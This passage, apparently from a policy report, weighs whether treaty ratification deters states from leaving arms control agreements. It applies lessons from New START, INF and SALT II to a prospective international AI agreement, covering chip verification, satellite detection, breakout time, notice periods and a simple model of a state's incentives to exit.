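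A ratified treaty's lifespan can also overstate how long the parties complied with it. Russia was formally a party to the INF Treaty until 2019, although the United States says it had been covertly violating the treaty for years. Russia was a party to the CFE Treaty for 31 years but stopped implementing it about halfway through.

SALT II, which would have capped American and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers, is the best evidence in this group that ratification changes behaviour. Without ratification, the treaty discouraged some increases for seven years but did not produce the cuts it called for. President Jimmy Carter signed it in June 1979, then asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Each government said it would respect the limits as long as the other did. For several years they largely kept to the ceilings on particular types of missile, though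 Washington accused Moscow of violations. But the Soviet Union never removed the roughly 250 missiles and bombers it would have had to give up if the treaty had entered into force. In May 1986 President Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the limits, and that November it exceeded them.

States gave more warning before leaving the ratified treaties. Each state that withdrew from one waited out the notice period, including Russia when it left Open Skies in 2021 and the CFE Treaty in November 2023. Russia also gave 150 days' notice before it suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007. Its suspension of New START was unusually abrupt for Russia, taking effect on the day it notified Washington.

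Still, advance notice of withdrawal comes from the exit clause, and an executive agreement can have one. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, and it gave a full year's notice when it first left, from November 2019 to November 2020. By contrast, President Donald Trump ended American participation in the Iran deal on the day he announced the withdrawal, though companies had 90 or 180 days to wind up their business before sanctions returned.

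In 2023, Russia suspended New START, which it and the United States had ratified, but promised to keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement, which had taken effect on signature without going to the Senate. Launch notices take little effort, and they lower the risk that a test launch looks like an attack. New START inspections would have let Americans into Russian bases during a war. The burden on Russia explains its choice far better than legal form does.

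### A statistical study of American agreements

Seven agreements are too few to separate the effect of ratification from that of other factors. Nyarko examined 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. He took them from *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of current agreements, and counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the list. The data end in 2012 because the department published no separate editions for the next two years.

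Nyarko compared the forms using survival analysis, which estimates the chance that an agreement still on the list one year will be gone the next. After he adjusted for the president, the subject, the partner country and how divided the American government was, ratified treaties still lasted longer than congressional-executive agreements. In an earlier draft, Nyarko attributed the difference to the political cost of Senate approval, in line with Martin's argument. He measured duration because compliance is hard to define, and even harder to compare between a tax treaty and a nuclear one.

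Koremenos (2019), a political scientist at the University of Michigan, objected in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that he had left out the most important variable, how long the parties meant the agreement to last. She compares an agreement that ends because it has done its job to a treatment that stops because a broken limb has healed. The United States and Taiwan made four food aid agreements between 1957 and 1967, each with its own quantities and terms. In a study of lifespans, these would appear as several short agreements, although the cooperation continued throughout.

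Koremenos's project drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty series, 76 of which included the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions, such as commodity prices, and far more likely to have an end date. Both differences were statistically significant. Executive agreements may therefore end sooner because governments choose them for short-term purposes.

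Two agreements that President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed on the same day in May 1972 illustrate the problem. The ABM Treaty had no end date, while an interim agreement on offensive missiles was to last five years. The ABM Treaty went to the Senate as a treaty, and both houses of Congress approved the interim agreement as an executive agreement. The treaty stayed in force about six times as long. But the two governments kept the interim agreement's limits as policy after it expired in 1977, and the United States did not renounce them until 1986.

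Nyarko's measure would also miss both of Russia's 2023 exits if the study were repeated today. His data include START I, New START's ratified predecessor, and treat its scheduled expiry in 2009 like any other ending. New START would look durable because the United States regarded it as in force until it expired in 2026, three years after Russia stopped carrying out most of it. The test ban would not appear at all because it has never been in force.

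The title of Swaine's (2019) reply to Nyarko, *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, alludes to the difference between being strong and living long. Nyarko's evidence is about how long agreements last. It also concerns a choice of procedures that almost no other country has, as he notes, citing Hathaway. His finding gives foreign governments some reason to prefer an American treaty to an American executive agreement, but it is very little evidence of what Russian or Chinese ratification is worth to the United States.

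### What exit clauses add

According to Nyarko, Koremenos found withdrawal provisions in 70 percent of a random sample of agreements. A later government can therefore often leave lawfully, whatever form the original commitment took.

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) analysed the withdrawal notice periods of 86 international agreements. Finke reports that a period of four months would fall at the 28th percentile, so most of the agreements required longer notice, and New START's three months was short. These figures describe what negotiators write into agreements, and a short notice period does not mean that states leave more often.

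Peacock et al. (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement*, cite the same article for the theory that withdrawal clauses can reduce free-riding, especially if the notice period is relatively long. A state free-rides when it benefits from other countries' restraint without contributing. The reasoning is probably that governments join more readily if they know they can leave, while a long notice period stops them from leaving as soon as it is convenient.

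Easy exit can also affect who joins an agreement. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) describes withdrawal clauses as pervasive, and Nyarko cites it for the point that easy termination makes an agreement more attractive to states that do not intend to comply. If so, a comparison of how long agreements last will mix the effect of exit rules on who joins with their effect on who leaves.

### Which agreements states choose to ratify

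Comparisons between ratified and unratified agreements have the same difficulty. Governments choose an agreement's legal form, and if they ratify mainly what they already intend to keep, ratified treaties will last longer even if ratification itself has no effect.

How serious this is depends on why presidents choose one form over the other, and the studies that Nyarko reviews disagree. Martin analysed 4,953 agreements from 1980 to 1999 and found that presidents tended to use treaties for more valuable relationships, judged partly by the size and wealth of the partner's economy. Those relationships were more likely to last anyway. Lawrence Margolis, who studied agreements from 1943 to 1977, thought the choice depended on how much support the president had in Congress. Hathaway examined 3,119 agreements from 1980 to 2000 and attributed the choice largely to habits formed decades earlier. If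 Margolis or Hathaway is right, the choice depends less on how committed a president is, and the longer life of treaties is better evidence that ratification helps.

Selection can also make ratification look useless. Rivals may save formal treaties for their hardest problems, since friendly governments can often manage with less formal agreements. Arms control treaties cover weapons that each side built to threaten the other, so they may break down more often than agreements on postal services or food aid, whatever their legal form. A comparison of New START with an average executive agreement would therefore be biased against ratification.

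Koremenos adds that states find it easier to ratify commitments that require little of them. The United States has ratified several human rights treaties of unlimited duration that required few changes in its behaviour. The temporary coffee agreements it joined from 1962, under which importing countries helped enforce export quotas, arguably required more. A treaty can last for decades because its members have little reason to leave.

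The same opposition affected both the legal form of the Iran deal and the US exit from it. President Barack Obama had little prospect of winning 67 Senate votes for the deal, and his secretary of state, John Kerry, told Congress in 2015 that getting treaties through the Senate had become practically impossible. That March, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke an agreement Congress had not approved. A Republican president did so three years later. It's hard to say how much difference the legal form made. The same is true of SALT II, because the collapse in US-Soviet relations that kept it from a Senate vote also made it less likely to last.

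The signalling argument is itself an argument about selection. If treaties last longer because only committed presidents choose them, a president's choice of a treaty gives foreign governments evidence of commitment. Pushing a reluctant president to use a treaty would then add no commitment and would make treaties a less reliable sign of it. Campaigners who want an AI agreement in treaty form because treaties last longer are right only if ratification itself makes leaving harder. Nyarko's data do not show whether treaties last longer for that reason or because of selection.

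### What two exits by one government can show

Russia's two exits in 2023 are close to a single piece of evidence that ratification fails to prevent exit. The same president and parliament made both decisions within nine months, during the same war and against the same rival. Of the two treaties, only New START was in force.

Russia's 2023 exits are enough to disprove the strong claims that ratification by itself keeps a determined government in a treaty and that the Russian parliament slows down a president it supports. The New START case also shows that a government can skip a notice period by calling its exit a suspension, at least if it is willing to accept the other side's response.

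The two exits cannot show how often ratification fails to prevent exit, because commentators picked them for being exits. Showing that would require a count of the treaties that Russia had ratified and did not leave during the same war, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. Even that count would be hard to interpret, since Russia may be staying in some of these treaties because they serve its interests, and the United States has accused it of violating the Biological Weapons Convention.

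The 2023 exits also do not show what Russia would have done under a weaker commitment. It might have abandoned a non-binding version of New START in 2014 or in March 2022, or it might have behaved exactly as it did. The 1991 initiatives, which lasted through both crises at least on paper, are a reason to doubt that legal form made much difference, but they required no inspections and so gave Russia less to object to.

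### A rival's exit and one's own next government

An American who wants the Senate to ratify an agreement may worry more about the next president than about the rival. The record justifies this worry, since all five American exits in the table came under a president who had succeeded one from the other party.

Ratification did not prevent the United States from leaving the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties. The Senate had approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, but later presidents withdrew from both without asking for its approval. Republican presidents negotiated and later abandoned all three treaties, so broad initial support did not guarantee that the country would stay in them.

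Ratification has restrained presidents who stayed in a treaty. In 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that the ABM Treaty allowed it to test new kinds of missile defence in space. Senator Sam Nunn answered that the Senate had approved the treaty on a narrower understanding, and Congress used its control of defence spending to limit the tests to what that understanding allowed. If Nixon had made the agreement alone, senators would have had no ratification record to cite. To stop a president from leaving a treaty, Congress would have to pass a separate law, like the untested one it passed for NATO in 2023.

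None of this helps against a rival whose parliament does not oppose its leader. In China, the Communist Party controls the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which decides whether to ratify or end important treaties. Chinese ratification of an AI agreement would probably protect the United States about as little as Russian ratification of New START did. American ratification might be worth more to Beijing or Moscow, which have both seen a new American president drop his predecessor's commitments. The United States could then bear most of the political burden of ratification to reassure the other side, and would have to protect itself in some other way.

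## How much warning an AI agreement could give

If a rival's parliament will not stop it from leaving an AI agreement, the other members can still try to protect themselves by learning of its departure in time to respond. Their chances depend on what they can observe once the rival stops cooperating and on how quickly it could benefit from leaving.

### Secret breaches and open exits

In a covert breach, a state violates an agreement while claiming to comply, and the other parties learn of it only if their verification works. In an open exit, the state announces that it is dropping its obligations. The other parties don't need inspectors to learn of the exit, but they urgently want to know what the state does next, and it can shut down many of their means of finding out.

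Russia did this under New START. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the United States relied on national technical means when it later judged that Russia might briefly have exceeded the warhead limit. Observing from a distance, the United States could suspect a breach but could not confirm it or rule it out.

Most checks in AI proposals are meant to catch secret violations. In their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher and colleagues accept that their methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones. They rely on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, force to deal with open violations.

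A state can also refuse inspections while claiming to remain committed to the treaty, as Russia did for six months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the RAND think tank, points out that the other parties can presume that such a refusal hides a real violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. An agreement could also define the refusal itself as a violation. The refusal would then serve as the warning, but it would help only if governments acted on it. The United States took almost six months to declare Russia's refusal a violation.

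### Checks that need the host's consent

Proposed AI agreements would mostly control the specialised chips on which developers train large models. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and divided chip control into three tasks: stopping misuse of chips already under monitoring, steering newly made chips into monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. The proposals focused most on the first task, which depends most on cooperation from the state concerned.

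Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that the chips stay there. Most of the other methods they review need years of research first, but they argue that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology.

The draft treaty would give inspectors continuous access to chips. It would ban any cluster outside monitored sites with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for a "challenge inspection". But the treaty's Executive Council would have to make that call by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of its own sites.

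An exit would end all this access at once, although the other parties would still know how many chips the departing country had and where it had kept them. American officials used Russia's last declaration in the same way, with less confidence each year. An inventory of chips might go out of date faster, since chips are much easier to move than missile silos.

The draft treaty's Coalition Technical Body would collect declarations and coordinate inspections, but would rely on member states for most of its intelligence. If a country left, the body could still pool what the remaining members knew, but its staff would have no right to enter that country's data centres. The draft also provides for separate American and Chinese verification efforts, built on each country's intelligence agencies. If China left, the American effort could continue, but without the access the treaty had given it.

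### Checks that survive an exit

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites, which can be used without anyone's permission, reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw. The main clue is the cooling equipment. A site of that size can fit into 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which usually serve much bigger buildings. Smaller sites are harder to spot, since one with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

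The 10-megawatt detection limit comes largely from one open study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed every one below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is about 600 times smaller than what the study suggests satellites can reliably find.

The largest AI data centres are easy to see. Epoch AI, a research group, studies data centres through satellite images, permits and company documents. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the biggest one it tracks, built by Amazon for Anthropic at New Carlisle, could draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment in November.

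A data centre would be harder to detect than these figures suggest if a state tried to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), a state could in principle train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater, though only in demanding conditions. The site would be much easier to find during construction, when observers could watch the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables, than after it was finished. Underground sites would be easier to maintain than underwater ones, and a state could disguise the digging as mining.

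Electricity use is a weaker clue. Utility records can show a large, steady load, but a cryptocurrency mine or a smelter can look similar, and a state that had left the agreement would no longer share its records. Its power lines and substations would still be visible from space.

If the United States or China openly left an agreement, the other parties would already know where most of the large data centres were. They would mainly want to know whether a banned training run had begun in one of them. Satellites would not reveal much about this, and Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to distinguish training from other work by outside measurements such as power consumption, especially if a state disguises the training.

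Records of chip sales would also still exist after a country left the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Members could also cut off a departing country's supply, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines used to print them. This would work less well against China, which has its own chipmakers, and it wouldn't affect chips a departing country already had.

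People are another source of warning. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence are three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe, and all three could provide some assurance with little preparation. How much is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Interviews would probably stop after an exit, but spying would continue. The draft treaty would have members offer asylum to informants.

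### Chips that need other countries' approval

Some proposals would let the remaining members disable a departing member's chips. The draft treaty's commentary describes three ways to do this but requires none of them. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters. Manufacturers could build locks into new chips so that the chips stop working unless several countries keep approving their use. Or members could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement.

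Unlike inspections, these measures take effect when cooperation ends, but they are far from ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around devices built into or attached to chips until much more research has been done. A state leaving the agreement would have the chips in its own buildings and could assign its best engineers to defeating the locks. Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more hopeful about one design, a secure processor in a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could develop and test a version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

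Governments may also refuse to give a rival an off switch for their data centres, since the rival could use it in an unrelated crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of it.

| Check | Needs the host's consent? | After an open exit | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and declarations | Yes | End at once; old inventories remain | Usable now |
| Satellite images | No | Continue | Usable now for undisguised sites above about 10 megawatts |
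| Utility power records | Yes | End; power lines stay visible | Usable now, given access |
| Chip supply records | Partly | Old records remain; chips made at home go unrecorded | Researchers have traced most chips to an owner |
| International monitoring body | Yes, for access | Loses access but can pool members' intelligence | Proposed |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | No | Continue, at more risk to informants | Usable now; reliability unclear |
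| Approval locks and kill switches | Yes, to install | Take effect, unless the leaver defeats them | Not yet secure against a determined state |

### The condition for timely warning

Warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to act:

**detection time + response time < breakout time**

Detection time runs from the start of a breach until the other parties discover it. Response time is how long they then need to offset it. Breakout time is how long a state that drops its obligations needs to gain an advantage the others cannot readily reverse.

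Suppose the other parties to an agreement need four months to respond to a breach. A state without a suitable data centre might take four months to build one and another three to train a model, which gives it a breakout time of seven months. The others must then detect the breach in under three months. A state that already has the chips and a suitable data centre can start training immediately and finish in three months, so a four-month response comes too late even if the others detect the breach instantly.

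When a state leaves an agreement openly, its announcement reduces detection time to zero, so better satellites and more inspectors can't give the other parties more time. Those parties have to respond faster or arrange in advance for breakout to take longer.

The United States and China are in the second position, since they already have large data centres. Scher and colleagues discuss this objection in the draft treaty. They write that if members dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so people could continue using today's AI systems, and they hope that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty would make up for the shorter breakout time.

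### Better figures for the example

Finke gives four months as the fastest completion of a frontier data centre to date, probably referring to Colossus, which the AI company xAI built in Memphis. The hardware supplier for Colossus put the time at 122 days, according to *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a blog post by the vendor Introl. But xAI started with an abandoned appliance factory, so it did not have to construct a building.

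Other sites have taken longer. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power, a range based partly on projections. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate that xAI's next Memphis site took six months to reach 200 megawatts, compared with about 15 months for other companies' large clusters. The other parties have up to five months to discover the breach if construction takes six months, and up to 11 if it takes a year.

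The gigawatt figures may exaggerate the time available, because a state could break the rules with a smaller site. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required.

Three months is a reasonable figure for a large training run. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) reports that OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, but calculates that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of that size in a month. A state with such a site could probably train a GPT-4-scale model within days and would need months only for a much bigger one.

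The computation needed to train an AI to a given level of capability also falls to a third each year, according to an estimate cited in the draft treaty. At that rate, a training run that takes three months today would take one month on the same chips next year. This is one reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research on AI algorithms as well as chips.

Detection time is harder to estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how small a data centre observers could find, but not how soon they would find it. Epoch AI says that low-resolution satellite images are available roughly every three days, weather permitting, while sharp ones are available only sporadically. It assumes that a data centre can usually start operating about 150 days after its roof is finished. An observer who recognised the site when the roof was finished would have about five months before training could begin, enough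 for a four-month response. This signal would be missing for a converted factory, which already has a roof. Epoch AI also uses American permits and company statements to date construction, and a rival government might publish nothing comparable.

The four-month response time is purely an assumption. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection, and the time needed after that depends on the kind of response. Under the draft treaty, an accused state would have five days to explain itself and 24 hours to admit inspectors, so the formal steps could take about a week. Sanctions would take longer to have an effect. A military strike could be quick, but governments might argue for months before ordering one.

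The others could also respond by training their own model. If they already had the chips, this would take about as long as the leaver's run, so they would finish later by the time they took to notice and decide. A state that was ahead when the agreement began could delay somewhat without falling behind. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, which suggests that the United States would have more time to respond to a Chinese exit than China would have to respond to an American one. That lead could change while an agreement was in force.

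### How fast each side could load more warheads

In *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Knox (2026) estimates how quickly the United States could load its spare warheads now that New START has expired. Knox expects Russia to take about as long for each type of force.

| Force | Time to load spare warheads | Extra US warheads | Extra Russian warheads |
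|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Weeks | 480 | 386 |
| Submarines | About six months | 950 | 352 |
| Land-based missiles | Years | 400 | 376 |

These are upper limits. The Federation of American Scientists considers 400 to 500 extra warheads more realistic for American submarines, because filling every missile would leave commanders with less choice of targets.

A country could load hundreds of weapons onto its bombers long before a four-month response ended, and New START's counting rule for bombers would have allowed this. But loading time differs from breakout time, because the other country could answer by loading more warheads of its own. Neither would obviously gain an advantage the other could not reverse.

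New START's negotiators also tried to slow any breakout by limiting spare launchers as well as deployed ones, which left each side with less to bring into service quickly. An AI agreement could slow breakout by restricting how much data can pass between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128, which could still run existing models but could not efficiently train a large one together. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. A state that left the agreement would then have to rewire its data centres before it could start a large training run.

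It is uncertain whether a newly trained AI model would matter more than a few hundred extra warheads. The three-month breakout time holds only if finishing one training run gives the state that leaves a lasting advantage. Scher and colleagues fear that AI could soon automate AI research and improve itself very quickly, and then a lead of a few months might be decisive. If rivals could catch up within a few months, breakout would take longer than the training run, and a four-month response might be fast enough.

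### Four months' notice or twelve

Finke proposes a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would draft conditions for relaxing the limits on AI, covering rogue systems, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

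Finke chose a four-month notice period based on a scenario in which a state that never joined obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest build so far took about four months, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale would take 12. A member that gave notice as soon as construction began would therefore be free to train larger models by the time the outsider could start. With a longer notice period, the outsider might overtake members while they were still bound by the limit.

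Finke's notice period is thus meant to protect states that want to leave, not to warn the ones that stay. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Finke also assumes that members have no reliable way to predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power. If members monitored chip sales well, they might see the threat earlier and could accept a longer notice period.

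The draft treaty has no end date and requires 12 months' notice to withdraw. During that year, a departing country would have to put its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment under control approved by the Executive Council, or permanently disable them, under supervision. It would also have to help the other members confirm that it could no longer build dangerous AI. If it later tried to develop superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with "protective actions", which include sabotage and military strikes.

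Giving up the chips would help the other members more than the year's notice. A state that left without them would have to acquire new chips, build a data centre and train a model, and other countries control most of the chip supply. But a government that wants to race ahead in AI is unlikely to surrender its computing power first. The clause suits a state that is leaving for another reason and wants to reassure the other members. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the clause goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

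### When a state does not wait

A notice period adds warning time only if the party leaving keeps to the agreement until the period ends. Russia avoided New START's three-month notice period by suspending the treaty instead of withdrawing. North Korea gave notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, halted its withdrawal just before the three months were up, and announced in 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice.

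Russia gave full notice before leaving the treaties on observation flights and conventional forces, but it had little to gain from leaving sooner. A state has the strongest reason to skip the notice period when a few months' head start is valuable, and the other members of an AI agreement would most need early warning in those cases.

The table uses a four-month response and a three-month training run. Every case begins with a public announcement, so detection time is zero.

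| Leaver's situation | Months until its model is finished | Time left after a four-month response |
|---|---|---|
| Has to build a data centre; gives no notice | 7 | 3 months |
| Owns the chips; gives no notice | 3 | None; the response is a month late |
| Owns the chips; honours four months' notice | 7 | 3 months |
| Owns and keeps the chips; honours 12 months' notice | 15 | 11 months |
| Owns the chips; gives no notice; locks hold for two months | 5 | 1 month |

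A state could also honour the notice period but use it to buy chips, build power plants and plan its first training run after leaving. Finke raises this problem for agreements with a fixed end date, since developers who expect the limits to lapse can prepare beforehand. Inspections therefore need to continue until the last day, and the agreement could treat any refusal to admit inspectors as an immediate exit.

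Locks on chips could make a notice period partly self-enforcing. If each chip needed a new licence every month, and the other members stopped issuing licences when a state left, that state could use its chips for at most another month, a third of the time needed for a three-month run. Three-month licences might let it finish. If a response took four months, the locks would only need to hold for a little over a month to make the response timely.

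But a state that planned to leave could practise defeating the locks on a few of its own chips while it was still a member. If it succeeded before announcing its exit, its breakout time would again be three months. The other members would depend on inspectors or informants to discover the work before the state left.

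## How to weigh legal form, verification and incentives

A state that owns enough chips and can defeat the locks on them may still stay in an AI agreement if its government expects to lose more by leaving than it would gain. Legal form, verification and incentives all affect that calculation. A simple model with invented numbers can help illustrate when each one matters.

### A model of the decision to leave

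Suppose that a state leaves an agreement, or secretly breaks it, whenever

**g(d + r) > c + ph**

The left side is the state's gain from breaking the commitment, which is g each month until the others respond. They take d months to detect the breach and r more to respond. On the right side, the state loses c once, for example through damage to its reputation. After the others respond, mutual restraint is over and the state also loses p each month for h months, for example because its rival is now racing too. Gains and losses are in points, which measure how much the government making the decision values the outcome.

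Let r = 4, c = 5, p = 1 and h = 12. The state then loses 5 + 12 = 17 points by breaking the agreement.

| Case | Gain | Loss | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret breach: g = 3, d = 4 | 24 | 17 | Yes |
| Same, with c doubled to 10 | 24 | 22 | Yes |
| Same, with d cut to 1 | 15 | 17 | No |
| Open exit: g = 5, d = 0 | 20 | 17 | Yes |
| Same, with c doubled to 10 | 20 | 22 | No |
| Same, with r cut to 3 | 15 | 17 | No |

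A state gains more per month from leaving openly than from violating the agreement in secret, because it can use its largest data centres once it stops hiding. Harsher consequences for breaking the commitment or a faster response can prevent an open exit, but better detection can't, since the other parties already know about it.

Suppose a state can either cheat or leave openly. At first it prefers to cheat, which puts it 7 points ahead, while leaving openly puts it 3 ahead. If better verification cuts detection to one month, the state no longer gains by cheating but still gains by leaving openly. If c doubles but detection stays slow, it cheats. It complies only if detection speeds up and c doubles. Legal form and verification therefore work better together than either does alone, at least if legal form does raise c.

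The model assumes that the gain stops when the others respond. If a state reaches breakout before then, it keeps its advantage, and its rivals may no longer be able to impose the loss.

The result also depends on what each government believes about AI. Finke assumes the members of an agreement would see the risk from AI as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s. A government that believed this would put a high value on p, because a renewed race would endanger its own people, while one that thought the danger exaggerated would see mainly the gain. Competition raises that gain for both the United States and China. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

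### Which terms legal form changes

Legal form mainly affects c, through the damage to a state's reputation. It can also affect the other terms. A law passed to carry out a treaty can give inspectors access to companies, which speeds up detection, or authorise sanctions in advance, which speeds up the response. A notice period gives the other parties time to respond, if the withdrawing state honours it.

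How much ratification adds to c, the loss a government faces if it leaves a treaty, is disputed, partly because governments tend to ratify treaties they already intend to keep. The loss also depends on when the government leaves, and one with better foreign relations than Russia had in 2023 would have more to lose.

It also matters whether anyone treats a breach as serious. Finke notes that members of the Paris Agreement had to submit new emissions plans by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had done so by September. The agreement is binding, but a government loses little by missing a deadline that most others have also missed.

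Even a high c helps little if detection is slow enough. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The convention has no formal inspection process, and the first important defector arrived in 1989, about 14 years after it entered into force. With detection that slow (168 months), cheating is worthwhile in the model even if the monthly gain is only 0.1 (17.2 points against 17). The United States rejected a proposal for verifying the convention because it feared for proprietary information, and AI companies would probably raise the same objection to inspectors.

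### Benefits that stop on exit

An agreement can raise p by giving its members something they would lose by leaving. Wasil and colleagues note that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons supports its members' peaceful uses of chemistry, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does the same for nuclear energy. They suggest that an AI agreement could share safe applications of AI. In the model, a benefit worth one point a month would raise p from 1 to 2 and the total loss from 17 to 29. That loss would be enough to prevent both the secret breach and the open exit.

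The Iran nuclear deal offers some evidence that such benefits work. Iran accepted limits and inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. After the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, Iran at first continued to comply, as IAEA reports confirmed, then complied less as the sanctions intensified. But the same history also supports the objection that a government providing a benefit can take it away for its own reasons, which gives its partner less reason to comply.

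Some benefits would also make an exit more dangerous. If the United States rewarded China with advanced chips, China would keep them after leaving and could train a large model sooner. Rented computing power would be a safer reward, because the owner could cut it off the day China left. American policy is moving away from offering either. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

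Chip sales may be losing their value as a reward. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, as it tries to build its own supply. He thought China was "probably many years behind". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none. He added that China would make its own if the US sold none.

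A penalty also can't deter an exit if it applies whether or not the state leaves. In mid-November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains and promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The group could help cut off a state that left an AI agreement. But to discourage China from leaving one, the group would have to treat China better while it complied.

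### Retaliation agreed in advance

Governments can spend much of the response time arguing about what to do, as the United States did when it took almost six months to declare Russia's refusal of inspections a violation. An agreement could settle some of these arguments beforehand by listing the consequences of each kind of breach. In the open-exit example, the other parties would need to cut only about 18 days from their four-month response to remove the advantage of leaving.

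Existing organisations offer limited models for enforcing an AI agreement. The IAEA reports violations to the UN Security Council, which decides on sanctions or force. The United States and China can each veto those decisions, so this procedure would be useless against either of them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, after Syria used chemical weapons and failed to cooperate with inspections. An AI organisation could have similar powers, but losing a vote would hardly matter to a government that expected a decisive lead in AI.

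The main danger of automatic penalties is a false alarm. If a power failure shut down the monitoring equipment at a data centre, the other side might suspect a breach, and automatic penalties would leave little time to check. The innocent government might then retaliate. The parties could reduce this risk by making only small, reversible penalties automatic, such as suspending a shared service, and leaving anything harsher to their leaders.

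Harsh penalties may also not be credible. A government that joined an agreement because it thought AI development was dangerous would be reluctant to retaliate by restarting its own development. The United States faced a milder version of this problem with New START. Exceeding the treaty's warhead limits itself would have hurt Russia more than the American countermeasures did, but it would also have ended the restraint that the United States wanted to preserve.

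### Readiness to resume development

A state that kept its chips, power supply and engineers ready could resume training soon after a rival left the agreement. The rival could therefore expect its lead to be shorter. The United States keeps spare nuclear warheads for a similar purpose.

A state that is ready to respond is also ready to leave. If readiness cut the response time from four months to two but raised the monthly gain from 5 points to 9, leaving openly would still be worthwhile (18 points against 17). Each government might also mistake the other's precautions for preparations to break out. Inspectors could watch the reserve sites and report any restart, but only until the host expelled them.

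The location of the data centres would also matter. On 20 November Trump said that he would not allow American companies to build them abroad. Keeping them at home would help the United States restart quickly, and would rule out the safeguard Scher and colleagues suggest of placing important data centres in third countries.

### Insulation from other disputes

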